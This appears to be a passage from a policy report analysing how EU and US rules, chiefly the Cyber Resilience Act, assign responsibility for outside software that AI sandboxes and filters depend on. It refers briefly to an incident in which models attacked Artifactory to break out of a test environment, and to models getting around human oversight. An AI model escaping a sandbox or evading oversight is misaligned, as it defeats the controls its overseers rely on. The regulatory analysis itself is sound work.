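Lawmakers created a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give long-term support to free software meant for commercial use. The law firm BCLP, in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, counts the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations among them. A steward must adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but nobody can fine it for breaking the rules. The boundaries of the role are still unclear. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a working group's white paper on the open questions. The group's members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch.

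Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Stewards' reporting duties appear to start only in December 2027. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the reporting system as open to them "once applicable".

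Both dates still stand, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026. But companies don't yet have all the technical standards they need. The first appeared only on 18 November, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The new reporting duty began just too late to apply to JFrog. Attackers were exploiting the critical flaw in Artifactory by 1 September, ten days before the start date, and Stanislavova writes that manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about when the duty began.

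The CRA counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. In OpenAI's July incident, its models attacked a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI itself was running, and lawyers could argue over whether a model is a malicious actor. JFrog would probably have had to report the incident anyway, under a separate rule on severe incidents that has no such condition.

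### Does it cover an agent's sandbox?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) usually applies to an agent that customers run on their own computers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the CRA covers software that users download and install but usually not software that runs remotely. People download both Claude Code and Codex. Codex is free and open source, but free software counts as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from another service, and Codex brings customers to OpenAI's paid models.

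Responsibility for bubblewrap depends on how it reaches the user. OpenAI includes a copy in Codex as a component of the product, so OpenAI would have to fix flaws in that copy. Anthropic tells Linux users to install bubblewrap from their distribution, so it could argue that bubblewrap is not part of Claude Code. Anthropic would still have to consider bubblewrap when assessing the risks of the environment Claude Code runs in, but that duty is vaguer. A company shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibility by asking customers to install part of the safeguard, and the Commission could rule this out in its next guidance.

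The table applies the same reasoning to other software. The main duties have not begun, so no court has tested it.

| Software | Who probably has the main duty under the CRA |
|---|---|
| Sandbox in a coding agent that EU customers download | The AI company |
| Seatbelt | Apple, as the maker of macOS |
| Bubblewrap, as its own project publishes it | Nobody, though an organisation that supports it could be a steward |
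| Content filter for a chatbot available only on a website | Nobody, though EU rules for cloud services may apply |
| Artifactory, when customers run their own copies | JFrog |
| OpenAI's internal test environment | Nobody |

A content filter could fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) if the chatbot also had a phone app. The CRA treats a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer developed the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The CRA might then cover the filter for people who use the app but not for those who use the website.

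Internal systems are a larger gap in the CRA's coverage. According to Orrick, a manufacturer's own development systems don't count as part of its products. The CRA would therefore have required JFrog to fix Artifactory, but it wouldn't have governed OpenAI's decision to make Artifactory the only route out of a test environment.

The CRA also does little about withdrawn features. Apple will have to fix security flaws in Seatbelt, but it can still remove `sandbox-exec` or change the language Seatbelt profiles are written in. Manufacturers have to tell customers when support for a product will end, but they don't have to say when they plan to drop a feature from it.

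Products that were on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until the manufacturer makes a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature that increases the security risk. Coding agents change so often that they probably won't stay exempt for long. Even after such a change, according to Orrick, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the entire product up to the new standard, so an older sandbox might remain exempt for longer than the rest of the agent.

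Where the main duties apply, they could affect default settings as well as components. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and a regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic how that fits with the requirement for secure defaults.

### What AI rules say about outside software

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's security measures mostly concern the theft of model weights, and include regular software updates and, where appropriate, processors with remote attestation.

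Signatories don't have to list the outside software that each safeguard needs or repeat their tests when that software changes. But they must update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. A broken sandbox could trigger this requirement, but only if the company noticed that it was broken.

The AI Act covers suppliers more fully in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The system's provider and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical help that the supplier will give. Most components published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so this rule would apply to a company like JFrog but not to bubblewrap's maintainers. Under the CRA, a high-risk system that demonstrably meets the CRA's security requirements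 also counts as meeting the AI Act's. The CRA's approach to components would therefore apply to such systems too, but most coding agents aren't high-risk.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. It must also cover the use of third parties, but this means outside assessors, not suppliers. Developers have to report critical safety incidents, but most of these involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a container flaw that let a model out without hurting anyone would often not have to be reported.

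SB 53 could still help, because California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. A promise in that framework to retest a sandbox after every kernel update would be enforceable. But a company can avoid the risk of a penalty by promising less.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under an accord with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

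The accord also covers protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Sandboxes have a similar purpose, but the January commitment doesn't mention the outside software that such protections need. The companies could add this software to their standards themselves. An auditor would learn much more by asking what a sandbox depends on and when the company last tested it than by only confirming that the company has one.

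### Do maintainers owe anything beyond the licence?

Depierre argues that a volunteer who publishes code "as is" owes its users nothing, which is persuasive for a library such as libxml2. Hugging Face's malware scanner probably relies on libxml2, but nobody had hired its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, to protect Hugging Face, and he warned users when he left. A volunteer shouldn't deceive users, as Jia Tan did with xz, but Wellnhofer doesn't seem to have owed them anything more.

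JFrog can't use the same defence for Artifactory, because it sells the product. It owes all its customers secure software and prompt fixes, whether or not they work on AI. Its responsibility for OpenAI's test environment is more limited. Under the CRA, a product's security is judged by its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use. Artifactory was intended to store packages for software companies, not to keep a model with hacking skills off the internet. JFrog could fairly have called that use unforeseeable before July 2026, but it would have more trouble doing so now.

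### Should foundations hold the critical projects?

A foundation can keep a project's passwords, trademarks and release rights when its maintainers leave, and it can require two people to approve every release. Requiring two approvals would have made Jia Tan's work harder. It would also mean that libxml2's next handover didn't depend on one tired person's judgment of a stranger's motives.

But belonging to a foundation doesn't guarantee that a project will have maintainers. Ingress NGINX ran out of maintainers even though Kubernetes belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Moving libxml2 to a foundation would do little for its security if nobody paid people to maintain it.

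Funding a maintainer through a foundation can also give the foundation legal duties. If Anthropic and OpenAI paid a foundation to support a bubblewrap maintainer, their regular payments would be evidence under the CRA that bubblewrap is meant for commercial products. The foundation would then probably be a steward. A steward's duties are light, and most well-run foundations already have a security policy, so this is no reason to avoid the arrangement.

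Artifactory doesn't fit this approach. A foundation couldn't take it over unless JFrog gave it up, and new ownership wouldn't have changed the role OpenAI gave Artifactory.

### Should AI companies answer for everything underneath?

This position fits both cases best. Only the company that builds a safeguard knows what the safeguard has to withstand, and only it can stop the system when something breaks. Medical device makers already work on this basis. Hugging Face can't prevent every flaw in libxml2, but it can isolate its malware scanner so that an attacker who takes over the scanner gains little else. OpenAI couldn't have known about the flaws in Artifactory, but it chose the network design and decided when to restart the tests.

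But making AI companies responsible for literally "everything" would go too far. If they had to pay for the damage from every unknown kernel flaw, some would replace standard components with their own to gain control, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the replacements would often be worse. Under a fairer rule, responsibility would depend on whether the company knew what its safeguard relied on, tested the safeguard against the threats it was meant to stop, and acted when it failed. The standard should also rise with the danger. A start-up that filters messages for a restaurant's chatbot doesn't need the same precautions as a company that tests models for hacking skills.

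This rule shouldn't excuse commercial suppliers. An AI company can read bubblewrap's source code, but it has less access to the code of Seatbelt's user-facing tools or a rented filter, so it needs information from the seller. The CRA requires manufacturers of products meant for use inside other products to give the buyer what it needs to meet its own duties. JFrog and OpenAI can each be responsible for their own part of the same failure.

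### Should regulators designate critical suppliers?

EU financial law has a model for this in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that would be hard to replace and whose failure could disrupt the financial system. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect designated suppliers, make recommendations and penalise those that refuse to cooperate. Each financial firm remains responsible for its own compliance.

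A similar system could work for the largest commercial suppliers to AI companies, such as cloud providers and Nvidia. A failure at one of these suppliers could weaken safeguards at several AI companies at once, and no single customer has the power to inspect a supplier thoroughly. Designating JFrog would be harder to justify. An inspection of JFrog might have found flaws in its Artifactory software, but wouldn't have revealed how OpenAI was using it.

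Designating libxml2 would be pointless or harmful if it brought the same duties. The project has no contracts to register or offices to inspect, and its volunteers could quit. A list of critical free software makes more sense as a guide to public spending, which is how the European Commission plans to use one.

Regulators also don't know enough yet to draw up such a list for AI safeguards. The CRA lets authorities collect SBOMs and study which components the EU depends on. But an SBOM only has to include a product's top-level dependencies, so it could include ClamAV and omit libxml2, which ClamAV depends on. It could also omit the copy of bubblewrap that a user installs separately.

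AI regulators would gain more from copying two of DORA's less dramatic requirements. One is the register, extended to include free software and operating-system features that come without a contract. The other is the exit plan that a bank must have for any outside service supporting a critical function. The CRA doesn't require such a plan, but an AI company that had one would already know what to do if Apple removed `sandbox-exec` or Google closed a filter.

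### Should AI companies own the components?

AI companies have already bought some of the tools they build with, and owning a safeguard's components would let them decide when fixes come out and what to remove. An AI company that owned libxml2 might need only a few of its functions and would have a good security reason to delete the rest, because less code gives attackers fewer flaws to find. Other users might depend on the deleted functions, so the project could become less useful to them even if the owner acted in good faith.

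A large company can also improve shared software to meet its own needs, as Google did with seccomp. But Google's changes needed approval from kernel developers who also had to consider other users. An AI company that employs a maintainer without controlling the project faces the same check, while a sole owner doesn't. Shared support for bubblewrap is therefore safer than having Anthropic or OpenAI buy it.

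Buying JFrog to secure a test environment would have been absurdly expensive, and it would have left OpenAI with the same network design.

### Will legal duties drive volunteers away?

Free-software organisations warned that the Commission's 2022 proposal for the CRA would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The worry was reasonable, since volunteers could quit to avoid taking on legal duties for unpaid work. Lawmakers then added the steward category. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, as broadly pleased with the outcome. The objection is much weaker against the final law.

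Volunteers may still be affected indirectly, because companies that have to check their components may send questionnaires to the people who wrote them. In January 2022, after the Log4Shell flaw, a large company that had never paid curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, demanded that he give detailed answers within 24 hours about a logging library that curl doesn't use. If hundreds of manufacturers do the same in 2027, they will add to the work of maintainers who already have too many security reports to read.

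The CRA allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which someone assesses a free component once and many manufacturers rely on the result. Users or public bodies can pay for the assessment, so the maintainer doesn't have to. Anthropic and OpenAI could commission a joint assessment of bubblewrap now, without waiting for such a programme, and publish it for other users. A volunteer who doesn't answer a company's email has broken no rule, and the company still has to check the component itself.
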